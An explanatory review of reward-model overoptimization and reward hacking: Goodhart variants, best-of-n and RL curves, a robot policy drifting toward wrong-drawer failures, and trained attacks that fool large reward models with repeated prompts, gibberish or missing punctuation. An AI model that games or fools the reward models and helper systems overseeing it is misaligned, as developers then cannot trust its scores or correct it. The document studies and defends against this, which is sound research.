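By the end of training, at step 476, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped from 50% to 7.2%. The curve falls without rising first. Guessing would achieve 50% on yes-or-no questions, and the formula contained no information that could have improved on that.

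The logged KL values are probably averages per token, because they look too small to be the KL of whole answers. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy K nats from the base policy can change the probability of any outcome by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. That is 6 percentage points for 0.0073 nats and 2 points for 0.0009, so accuracy could differ by at most 8 points between the first and last rows of the table. The measured difference is 17 points, though some of the excess may be chance, as there were only 84 questions. Early in training an answer had about 136 tokens, so a per-token average would put the KL of a whole answer at around 1 nat by step 45. The fall would still be early, but not far from the 1.8 nats at which best-of-n sampling peaked with crowdworkers.

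The collapse happened because the formula rewarded length, and the answers grew until they reached the limit of 256 tokens. The prompt asked for the "Yes" or "No" on the last line, and many answers were cut off before it. The share with a properly formatted conclusion fell from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 answers that reached a conclusion, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but the sample is too small to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

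Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the policy had also learned to be noncommittal, and they trained it only once. Their experiment shows how badly a crude formula can fail, but it provides little evidence about learned reward models.

### Robots

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used learned reward models to train a policy, a network that controls a robot arm, to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a reward model for robots, estimated the probability of success from camera images of each attempt. A simulator recorded which drawer had actually opened. The researchers also trained policies against a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and against the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

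| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the policy opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14%. Training against either learned reward model increased both rates. Success serves as the gold reward here, so a developer who tracked only success would have seen no overoptimization and missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

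The same thing happened on a physical robot. In 120 trials of each kind of policy, the base policy opened the wrong drawer 8% of the time, the Robometer policies 24%, and the policies trained on the simulator's record 10%.

Robometer had passed the usual test of a reward model, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little and were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Wrong-drawer attempts made up 17% of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

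The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under weak optimization, any kind of attempt with an above-average reward becomes more frequent, even if another kind scores higher. Luo and colleagues report average Robometer scores of 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures.

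The next table applies that solution to these numbers. For simplicity, it treats every attempt as getting the average score for its kind. It uses λ = 0.5, chosen to give a change of about the right size.

| Outcome | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 47% | 48% |

Even this crude version gives nearly the right result. The policy stopped producing low-scoring failures and instead produced a mixture of successes and wrong-drawer failures.

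Stronger optimization can turn the same error into a drop in success. In a more restricted setup, Luo and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 random starting points for the robot's movements. When they trained it against Robometer with GRPO, it learned to pick the highest-scoring starting points. Those mostly led the robot to the wrong drawer, and success fell in both runs.

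The researchers also tested the rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They arranged the objects in three ways and used the rule to predict, from the base policy's attempts alone, that Robometer training would increase wrong stacks in only one arrangement. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

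This is much better evidence of exploitation than a falling curve, because the researchers identified the error first and then saw the policy move towards it. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but was largely insensitive to which one. The base policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so finding the error didn't require rare or bizarre inputs.

### Images

Image generators also appear to overoptimize, although the evidence here is second-hand. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work on diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, as reporting that a held-out measure of quality declined as optimization continued. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the survey by Wang and colleagues, lists high-contrast artifacts among the surface features that such optimization amplifies.

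### Where the hump appears

| Setting | Proxy | Judge of quality | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Learned | Hired labelers | Hump |
| Instructions, 2023 | Learned from human labels | Crowdworkers | Hump |
| Instructions, 2023 | Learned from consistent GPT-4 labels | GPT-4 | Rise, no fall by n = 1,024 |
| Legal questions, 2026 | Hand-written | Correct answers | Fall, no rise |
| Robot drawer, 2026 | Learned | Simulator and physical robot | Rise, with more wrong-drawer failures |
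| Robot drawer with 24 starting points, 2026 | Learned | Simulator | Fall with Robometer and GRPO |

Quality seems to rise and then fall only if the proxy contains some real information about quality and scores some bad answers above good ones. Without that information, which the legal formula lacked, there is no rise. Unless some bad answers outscore good ones, stronger selection won't replace the good with the bad. The main drawer runs met the first condition, but the policy still produced many low-scoring failures that further optimization could remove, so success kept rising. Optimization can also stop before the fall, as in the KL-penalized runs of Wang, Du and colleagues, where the gold reward mostly levelled off.

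The hump is therefore well supported for text and learned reward models, including with human judges, if the optimization is strong enough or the labels noisy enough. A proxy-gold gap is much more widespread and requires only that selection favours something besides quality. It can open while measured quality is still rising, so a policy can be exploiting the reward model's errors even when the gold curve is going up.

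## Can ordinary error in the proxy explain the fall?

Some kinds of ordinary error in the proxy can make the gold reward fall. Random noise that is equally strong on every answer opens a gap between proxy and gold reward, but the gold reward keeps rising. It falls only if the errors favour worse answers or are much larger on some answers than on others. These errors can be unremarkable and easy for the optimizer to find.

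### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the four effects that Gao and colleagues used to sort their results.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player.

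Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. This can happen because a simple rule that fits ordinary cases fails on extreme ones, or because conditions change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, and the action breaks the link to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the measure without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the usual example, which may be invented, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

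Gao and colleagues matched these effects to the two coefficients in their formulas. The proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d, and α is the slope of the linear part of the gold reward. They took the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attributed the downward bend, β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, so a smaller β in larger proxies would mean that those proxies are more robust. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, informative answers may be both longer and better, so a proxy that rewards length would also select padding. They expected no adversarial Goodhart because their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

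This matching works better for best-of-n sampling than for reinforcement learning. Changing the unit of KL multiplies α by a constant in the best-of-n parabola, but in the logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning, the new α also depends on β. For example, two proxies that both have α = 1 in nats, one with β = 0.5 and the other with β = 0.3, have α values of 0.91 and 0.88 in bits. The α of a reinforcement learning curve is therefore not a clean measure of noise.

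The term adversarial Goodhart can also be confusing, because it requires another agent with its own goals. An adversarial example found by best-of-n sampling or PPO involves no such agent, so it counts as extremal Goodhart. A mild tendency to overrate long answers also counts as extremal Goodhart, so that label does not separate exploits from ordinary errors.

### Noise causes a shortfall

Suppose that the gold reward X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The proxy reward is U = X + Z, where Z is independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance τ². Let k = σ²/(σ² + τ²). The quantity X − kU has zero covariance with U, because σ² − k(σ² + τ²) = 0. When two quantities are jointly normal, as these are, zero covariance makes them independent. The average of X − kU is therefore zero whatever the value of U, which gives

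$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,u$$

Gao and colleagues call this the regressional Goodhart identity and prove that it also holds approximately for other noise distributions if the noise is small.

If the gold reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of +3 has an expected gold score of only +1.5. When the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 answers has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average gold score of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Half of the apparent gain comes from error, however many answers are sampled. A higher proxy score still always means a higher expected gold score, because k, the expected gold score as a fraction of the proxy score, is always positive. This kind of error therefore can't make the expected gold score fall, and Gao and colleagues concluded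 that either a different kind of noise or a different Goodhart effect must explain their falling curves.

Statisticians and economists call this shortfall the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n sampling to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

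Noisy measurement can do harm when it leads developers to replace something good with something worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with noise whose standard deviation is also e. If developers accept the change only when it measures as an improvement, the measurements of accepted changes are too high by 1.53e on average, so an accepted change appears to improve the system by about half of e when it actually makes it worse by e. Best-of-n sampling doesn't replace a better option in this way, because all n answers come from the base policy. Even a proxy made of pure noise would, on average, pick answers as good as the base policy's.

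Letting the noise depend on quality doesn't produce a hump either, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give the goal a variance a, the error a variance b and the two a covariance c. Among cases that score above a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is about

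$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

This is a straight line in m. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its slope is 0.62 for c = 0.3 and 0.78 for c = −0.3. The slope can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and is negatively correlated with it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for instance, the slope is −0.25 and quality declines from the start. No choice of a, b and c makes quality rise and then fall.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, within the selected group, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. They call this benign Goodhart when the goal still rises. Optimizing against a reward model may therefore keep improving answers even if the model ranks heavily optimized answers inaccurately.

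Independent noise can cause a fall, however, if it is much larger on some answers than on others. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exactly right for 99% of answers. For the remaining 1%, chosen at random, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 10.

| Proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 2.76 |
| 4 | 1.09 |
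| 5 | 0.07 |

Fewer than one answer in three million has a true quality above 5, but a large error can easily push an answer's score that high. As n grows, best-of-n sampling moves down this table, and quality rises and then collapses.

Quality falls back towards the base policy's level here. Under best-of-n sampling, error that is independent of quality can't push it below that level, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance as a worse one of reaching any given score. The selector that picked starting points for a robot arm, however, ended with a lower success rate than it began with, so the errors in its reward model must have been related to quality.

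### One overrated answer is enough

The errors are related to quality in the three-answer case from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*:

| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Weaker | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

With best-of-n sampling, the bad answer wins unless all n draws miss it, and they miss it with probability 0.98ⁿ. The weaker answer wins only if every draw produces it, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The average quality is therefore

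$$0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.98^n - 0.3 \times 0.49^n$$

| n | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 32 | 0.630 | 0.662 |
| 128 | 0.638 | 0.438 |

Between n = 4 and n = 128, the proxy score rises by only 0.025 while quality nearly halves. The paper itself optimizes by exponential tilting, under which quality peaks at about 0.86 near λ = 0.035 and falls to 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

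This proxy is excellent by the usual tests. Its correlation with quality is 0.88 across the base policy's answers, and when two draws differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. The proxies that Wang, Du and colleagues optimized against in 2026 were 79.8% accurate. Always giving the bad answer takes the policy only 3.9 nats from the base policy, because the base policy already gives that answer one time in fifty. Wahi makes the more general point that a proxy can have a large error close to the base policy and a small error far from it.

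The shape of any best-of-n curve depends on how the quality of the base policy's answers varies with their proxy scores. If average quality rises with proxy score up to some level and falls beyond it, as it does here, the curve has at most one peak. Khalaf and colleagues derive conditions under which such curves have a single turning point or none.

The position of the peak gives a rough idea of how common the overrated answers are. An answer that the base policy gives once in a million tries would have almost no effect on best-of-16 sampling. Yet when Dubois, Li and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the answers in 2023, the best-of-n win rate stopped improving at around n = 16. If scores are normally distributed, doubling n from 16 improves the best answer by about 0.3 standard deviations. Even terrible overrated answers would have to appear at least once in a few hundred tries to cancel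 that gain.

Errors this common look ordinary, since annotators comparing 10,000 pairs would have seen dozens of them. The estimate applies only to best-of-n sampling, because PPO can make very rare answers common.

### A proxy that is too simple

Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal Goodhart with length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, however long they get.

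A toy model of this mistake reproduces the shape found for best-of-n sampling. Suppose the base policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and an answer x hundred words longer than average has true quality 2x − x², which peaks at 300 words. The proxy has learned only the linear term, 2x. It correctly ranks any two answers under 300 words, and about 98% of the base policy's answers are that short.

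Exponential tilting towards the proxy raises the average length without changing the spread. If the average rises by s hundred words, the KL divergence is 2s² nats, the proxy reward rises by 2s, and true quality rises by 2s − s².

| KL (nats) | Average length (words) | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 300 | 2 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 350 | 3 | 0.75 |
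| 8 | 400 | 4 | 0 |
| 12.5 | 450 | 5 | −1.25 |

Since s is proportional to d, the proxy reward is a straight line in d and the gold reward is a parabola, d(α − βd). The proxy is a straight line fitted to a curve, with no noise or strange blind spots. This example doesn't prove that the 2022 proxies failed in the same way, and it doesn't produce the logarithmic shape that Gao and colleagues found for PPO.

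### Heavy-tailed error

The size of the rarest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. It shows that whether a KL penalty protects a policy from a faulty proxy depends on the tail of X. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for power laws. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

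Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as λ, the weight on the KL penalty, falls to zero.

The proxy score U is the sum of true quality V and error X. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies the base probability of each answer by $e^{U/\lambda}$, which equals $e^{V/\lambda} \times e^{X/\lambda}$. If V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of errors but not the distribution of quality. The policy therefore has the same average quality as if it had optimized V directly at the same λ. The error only increases the policy's KL divergence from the base policy.

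With heavy-tailed error, the average of $e^{X/\lambda}$ is infinite, so the argument no longer holds. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, while their quality matches the base policy's.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. For a large t, we can raise the share of answers with errors above t to 10/t and reduce the probability of every other answer by the same factor.

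| t | Share above t before | Share above t after | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | About 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | About 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | About 15 |

The further into the tail the policy goes, the less KL it needs for the same gain. In the last row, it leaves 99.999% of its answers unchanged, so average quality stays almost the same. With an exponential tail, the same method needs about 15 nats for a gain of 15 regardless of t, and with a normal tail it needs more as t grows.

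Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They found the same divide for an optimizer that keeps every answer whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If quality and error are both light-tailed, a very high proxy reward usually reflects both good quality and a lucky error, but if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, the high reward almost always comes from a very large error.

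The theorem proves that such low-KL policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL both keep growing. They also found little sign of heavy tails in real reward models. Scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found none that would let a policy reach high proxy reward at low KL.

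*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) agrees that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but describes rare extreme scores as plausible when the prompts change or the reward model is badly calibrated. A sample of 16,000 answers can't reveal errors much rarer than one in 16,000.

### Why light tails did not prevent the hump

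If reward models have light-tailed errors, the theorem seems to predict that the gold reward will keep rising, yet it fell in the 2022 experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent of quality. The features a proxy overrates may themselves make an answer worse, as with the padded answers above. They also mention that the errors of OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than those of the open models, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

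Their result concerns the limit of extreme optimization, and quality can still fall before that limit. The proxy with large noise on 1% of answers has light-tailed, independent error, but quality still rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling. Quality would eventually recover, but only at proxy scores of nearly 300.

Kwa and colleagues show that the independence assumption is hard to weaken. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of quality, and quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to answers with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others without error. Very high scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers that received large positive noise.

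The paper gives 0 as the average quality in the limit. It should be 1, because the best of the mediocre answers need the least luck to reach a high score. In either case, quality doesn't grow without bound. Before the limit, average quality rises from 0.56 for answers that score above 0 to 0.74 for those above 1, then falls to 0.34 for those above 3. A reward model can therefore produce a hump just by being less reliable on mediocre answers.

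When heavy-tailed error also depends on quality, optimization can leave quality lower than it would be with no optimization at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is the weak kind, since quality only returns to the base level.

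Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which quality averages 1 and can't be negative, and the error follows a power law but tends to be larger when quality is lower. In one version, answers that score above 10 have an average quality of about 0.14, and those that score above 20 about 0.003. Giving the error a lighter tail in their example lowers quality further at high enough scores, so the tail alone does not determine how bad the outcome is.

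### When proxy and gold reward agree on average

Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart can't be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes"). Both can be true, because nobody can remove the noise from a score, but one can replace the score with the quality one should expect given that score.

In the example with equal variances, the correction replaces a score of +3 with +1.5, which removes the gap without changing the ranking of the answers. In the example with large noise on 1% of answers, the correction also changes the ranking. A raw score of 3 becomes 2.76 and a raw score of 5 becomes 0.07, so the answer with the lower raw score now ranks higher and the fall disappears.

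Aouad and colleagues apply the same correction in general. The ideal proxy in their 2026 scaling law is the posterior mean, the average gold reward of an answer given all the comparison data, and a short calculation in their appendix shows why it matches the gold reward on average. Suppose a policy sees only the data T and the prompt, and picks answer i with probability $\pi_i$. Given the data, its expected gold reward is

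$$\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathbb{E}[R_i \mid T] = \sum_i \pi_i\, \hat r_i$$

where $R_i$ is the gold reward of answer i and $\hat r_i$ is its proxy reward. The right-hand side is the policy's expected proxy reward. Averaging over the possible datasets gives the same equality overall.

The identity assumes that the prompt carries no information about the values of the answers it makes relevant, beyond what the data already contain. It also assumes that the posterior mean starts from correct assumptions about how quality varies. The equality is an average over all the datasets and true values that those assumptions allow. With any one dataset, even an ideal proxy may overrate some answers, and a policy that seeks them out will then do worse than the proxy predicts.

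Since an ideal proxy has no proxy-gold gap on average, a measured gap shows how much the trained proxy overrates the answers the optimizer reaches, compared with the ideal estimate from the same data. This is an inference from the identity, and Aouad and colleagues neither state nor test it. It also requires both rewards to be on the same scale. Wahi points out that the gap changes if the proxy's units or zero point change, and suggests subtracting the gap at the base policy.

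On this reading, best-of-16 sampling and a long PPO run test different parts of the same reward model, so a small gap for one is little evidence about the gap for the other. For the gold reward to fall as well, the optimizer has to move to answers that are worse by the ideal estimate, which happens only if the trained proxy overrates them. The gap measures only how much the proxy overrates an answer, so an absurd string of tokens and a padded but sensible answer count equally if the proxy overrates them by the same amount.

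## Do the optimized answers resemble adversarial examples?

Optimized answers mostly don't resemble adversarial examples. After quality began to fall, best-of-n sampling and PPO usually produced fluent answers with moderate faults. Reward models do have adversarial examples, but ordinary optimization has rarely found them. Policies trained specifically to fool some of the best open reward models succeeded on most prompts, even against a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

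### What would count as a resemblance

Gold reward can fall only if the reward model overrates some bad answers, so if every such answer counted as an adversarial example, the answer to this question would be yes whenever gold reward fell. Adversarial examples for image classifiers have more specific features. They almost never occur in ordinary data, the classifier is badly wrong about them, and finding them requires searching for the classifier's errors. Many of them also fool other classifiers, and larger or more accurate classifiers still have them. The 2022 curves and sampled answers give some evidence on whether optimized answers share most of these features.

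Best-of-n sampling limits how rare the bad answers it selects can be under the base policy. It makes no answer more than n times as likely, because the factor $n u^{n-1}$ is never larger than n. If bad answers make up a tenth of what best-of-1,000 sampling selects, they must make up at least one in 10,000 of the base policy's answers. For the riddle about what is full of holes, an answer about a tornado had the highest proxy reward from n = 100 to n = 1,000, which suggests that roughly one in a thousand of the base policy's answers scored that high. By contrast, no camera would produce the exact pattern of pixel changes that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. PPO doesn't limit rarity in this way, but the sample answers in the 2022 paper all come from best-of-n sampling.

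The misjudgements were also fairly mild. The answer to the riddle with the lowest gold reward was the rambling passage about mussels, which came before any optimization. A person would see at once that the tornado answer is wrong, but it is a grammatical attempt at the question, and a proxy with only 12 million parameters is probably bad at riddles. In other experiments with the same kind of prompts, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies fail in an ordinary way, by writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

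The fall in gold reward didn't need a targeted search either, because best-of-n sampling produced it just by ranking ordinary answers. The 2022 curves can't show whether exploits transfer between models, since they record only the errors that the gold model did not share. Larger proxies held up better under optimization, which counts against the adversarial reading, but none had more than 3 billion parameters. Even if Gao and colleagues were right that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, an optimizer can find an adversarial example without trying to manipulate anything.

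### Why some researchers expect exploitation

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the general argument in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), before the curves were published. They consider a neural network that has learned people's goals and a second network trained to maximize the first one's output. They argue that the second network has an incentive to find and exploit any errors in the first, much as attackers do with adversarial examples. They conclude that learned proxies must become "more adversarially robust" and that developers should test them regularly for loopholes. John Schulman, one of the paper's four authors, later co-wrote the 2022 study.

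Hendrycks and colleagues equate robustness to optimizers with adversarial robustness, and they define attacks broadly. They note that a malicious program can evade a detector without resembling any particular harmless program. By this definition, a reward model that overrates long answers is also vulnerable to attack. Their conclusion is about what developers need from reward models, and it would hold even if ordinary error caused every fall in answer quality that researchers have measured since.

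Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check it. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a post from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave (2023) expects the main system to exploit a helper if it can and if training rewards it for doing so.

For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, Gleave rates the main system's ability as medium and its incentive as high, which makes the overall risk high. Gleave acknowledges that these ratings are subjective. The incentive is high because training directly maximizes the helper's score, so even a simple optimizer with no plan will push towards the helper's errors. Imitation learning, which trains a model to copy human examples, gets a low incentive rating because fooling a helper would not make the model better at copying them.

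Much of the evidence in the post comes from other kinds of AI system. Gleave and others trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman player of the board game Go. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because developers design them to withstand opponents.

The attacking program had no realistic chance of winning by playing better Go, so it had to exploit an error. But a policy in training can also raise its score by writing better answers, which is probably easier at first than finding the reward model's mistakes.

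The post also cites the most heavily optimized summaries from OpenAI's 2020 study as an example of reward models giving high scores to gibberish, but those summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the texts they summarized.

### Does a reward model need to withstand everything?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the post, arguing that developers don't need a reward model that stays accurate under unlimited optimization, because they can keep collecting human comparisons as the policy changes. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy tends to write. If the policy starts to use an exploit, people will rate the answers that use it lower, and the next version of the reward model will stop rewarding them. On this view, poor robustness only means that training needs more labels, and Greenblatt thought larger models needed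 fewer.

Gao and colleagues had already estimated what repeated labelling could be worth. Suppose that a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta \ln(d/k))$ to the gold reward. The total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.5, one round gives a gold reward of about 1.8 and four rounds give about 4.3. The formula can't hold for every number of rounds k, because the gold reward would grow without limit. In simulations from 2025, the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

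Greenblatt and Gleave in effect disagree about the formula's main assumption. If α and β stay the same, each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the base policy.

Gleave accepted much of Greenblatt's argument. At worst, repeated labelling would leave a policy moving from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. But Gleave thought the number of labels needed could be enormous. It would be modest if a reward model learns a general lesson from a few corrected exploits, but it might grow exponentially if people have to label most exploits individually. Gleave was most worried about cases where developers want a model to do much better than the people whose text it learned from, because optimization would have to go on much longer and people might not be able to supply labels fast enough.

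Both sides accept that an optimizer can exploit errors in a fixed reward model. They disagree about how much work it takes to keep correcting those errors, and curves for a single fixed reward model can't measure that.

### A policy trained to fool reward models

Another way to test the adversarial interpretation is to search for adversarial examples and compare them with the answers that ordinary optimization produces. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with two reward models at a time, one to attack and one for comparison.

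They used reinforcement learning to train a policy, initially an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, to write answers that scored high with the target and very low with the second model. The second model's score counted for 8 to 12 times as much as the target's. The policy earned this reward only when the target scored its answer above the average for the initial model's answers to the same prompt. If two reward models disagree this sharply, at least one is wrong, and an answer that gets a very low score from either is likely to be bad.

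Bukharin and colleagues first repeated the 2022 design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 8-billion-parameter proxies. They counted an attack as successful if the proxy scored one answer above another answer to the same prompt and the gold model ranked the two in the opposite order. Their strict criterion required the proxy's score to be above average and the gold score to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. They describe this gold-score cutoff as the bottom 5% of ordinary answers, though it is the bottom 2.5% if the scores are normally distributed.

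For comparison, they overoptimized a policy in the ordinary way, training it for 150 steps when 50 gave the best results. They then attacked three leading open reward models. Four annotators judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method had produced which answers.

| Target | Judge | Success of the trained attack | Success of the overoptimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion proxy, training prompts | Gold model | 99% | 8% |
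| 8-billion proxy, training prompts | Gold model, strict criterion | 93% | 3% |
| Skywork, 27 billion | People | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | People | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | People | 79% | 18% |

The answers from the trained attack fit the definition of an adversarial example. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. The overoptimized policy often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting, and Bukharin and colleagues note that these answers were not necessarily worse than the starting model's.

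The largest reward model was still vulnerable to attack, at 79%. This is lower than the Skywork model's 100%, but the two models also differ in their training data, and the attacks used different second models, so size may not explain the difference. The gap between 79% and 83% is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

Ordinary optimization probably misses these answers because they don't have especially high scores. The trained attack only had to get an above-average score from the target, and beyond that its training mainly lowered the second model's score. In one comparison, the adversarial answers scored about the same as ordinary answers on the target. An optimizer that only maximizes the target's score gains nothing by dropping punctuation if normal text scores as well or better.

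The strict success rate depended heavily on the details of the search. It fell from 93% to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the requirement of an above-average score. *Textfooler*, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never met the strict criterion.

The comparison somewhat favours the trained attack, because Bukharin and colleagues generated four of its answers for each prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most. The success rate is also a poor measure of how far a policy has fallen from its peak. A policy well past its peak can still write better answers than it did at the start, in which case most of its answers won't count as successful attacks.

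Rare but severe errors could still explain a small fall in average gold reward. Suppose 3% of answers drop from one standard deviation above the base policy's average to two below it. The average then falls by 0.09 standard deviations, about the same as the largest drop in the KL-penalized runs of Wang, Du and colleagues. A large fall would require many more answers to get worse.

### Do the attacks work on other reward models?

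Adversarial images often fool classifiers other than the one they were made to attack, but the attacks on reward models worked mostly on the models they targeted. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

The method partly explains this. The attacks on the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter models used the 70-billion-parameter model as the second model, so training favoured answers that did not fool it. The attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used an in-house reward model instead. That attack did not transfer to the 340-billion-parameter model, which is therefore better evidence that the 70- and 340-billion-parameter models have different weaknesses.

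The 8-billion-parameter proxies give stronger evidence of this. The target and the second model were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data. Yet for nearly every prompt, the attack found an answer that got an above-average score from one and a very low score from the other. Two models trained on the same data should share an ordinary bias, such as overrating long answers. An error that depends on the order of the data is more like an accident of one network, as one would expect of an adversarial example.

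Bukharin and colleagues also measured how well disagreement between the two proxies predicted the gold reward. The correlation was −0.70 for answers from the trained attack but −0.05 for ordinary answers, where disagreement was nearly useless as a sign of poor quality. The two proxies therefore seem to make largely the same errors when telling good ordinary answers from mediocre ones, and a second reward model can't reveal errors it shares with the first.

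Language models also judged these attacks, and their verdicts are weak evidence that the attacks transfer between models. People judged 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter reward model successful, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% for Llama 405B. The test was stricter for the language models, because their verdicts counted only if they were the same with the answers in either order. But Llama 405B confirmed 99% of the attacks on the Skywork model. The 70-billion-parameter reward model is itself a Llama model, so Llama 405B may share some of its blind spots. If so, an experiment that used Llama 405B to supply the gold reward would miss most of these failures.

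### What adversarial training changed

Bukharin and colleagues then used the adversarial answers to repair the reward models. They paired each one with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary answer as preferred, which required no human labelling. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of attack and retraining, their attack no longer worked.

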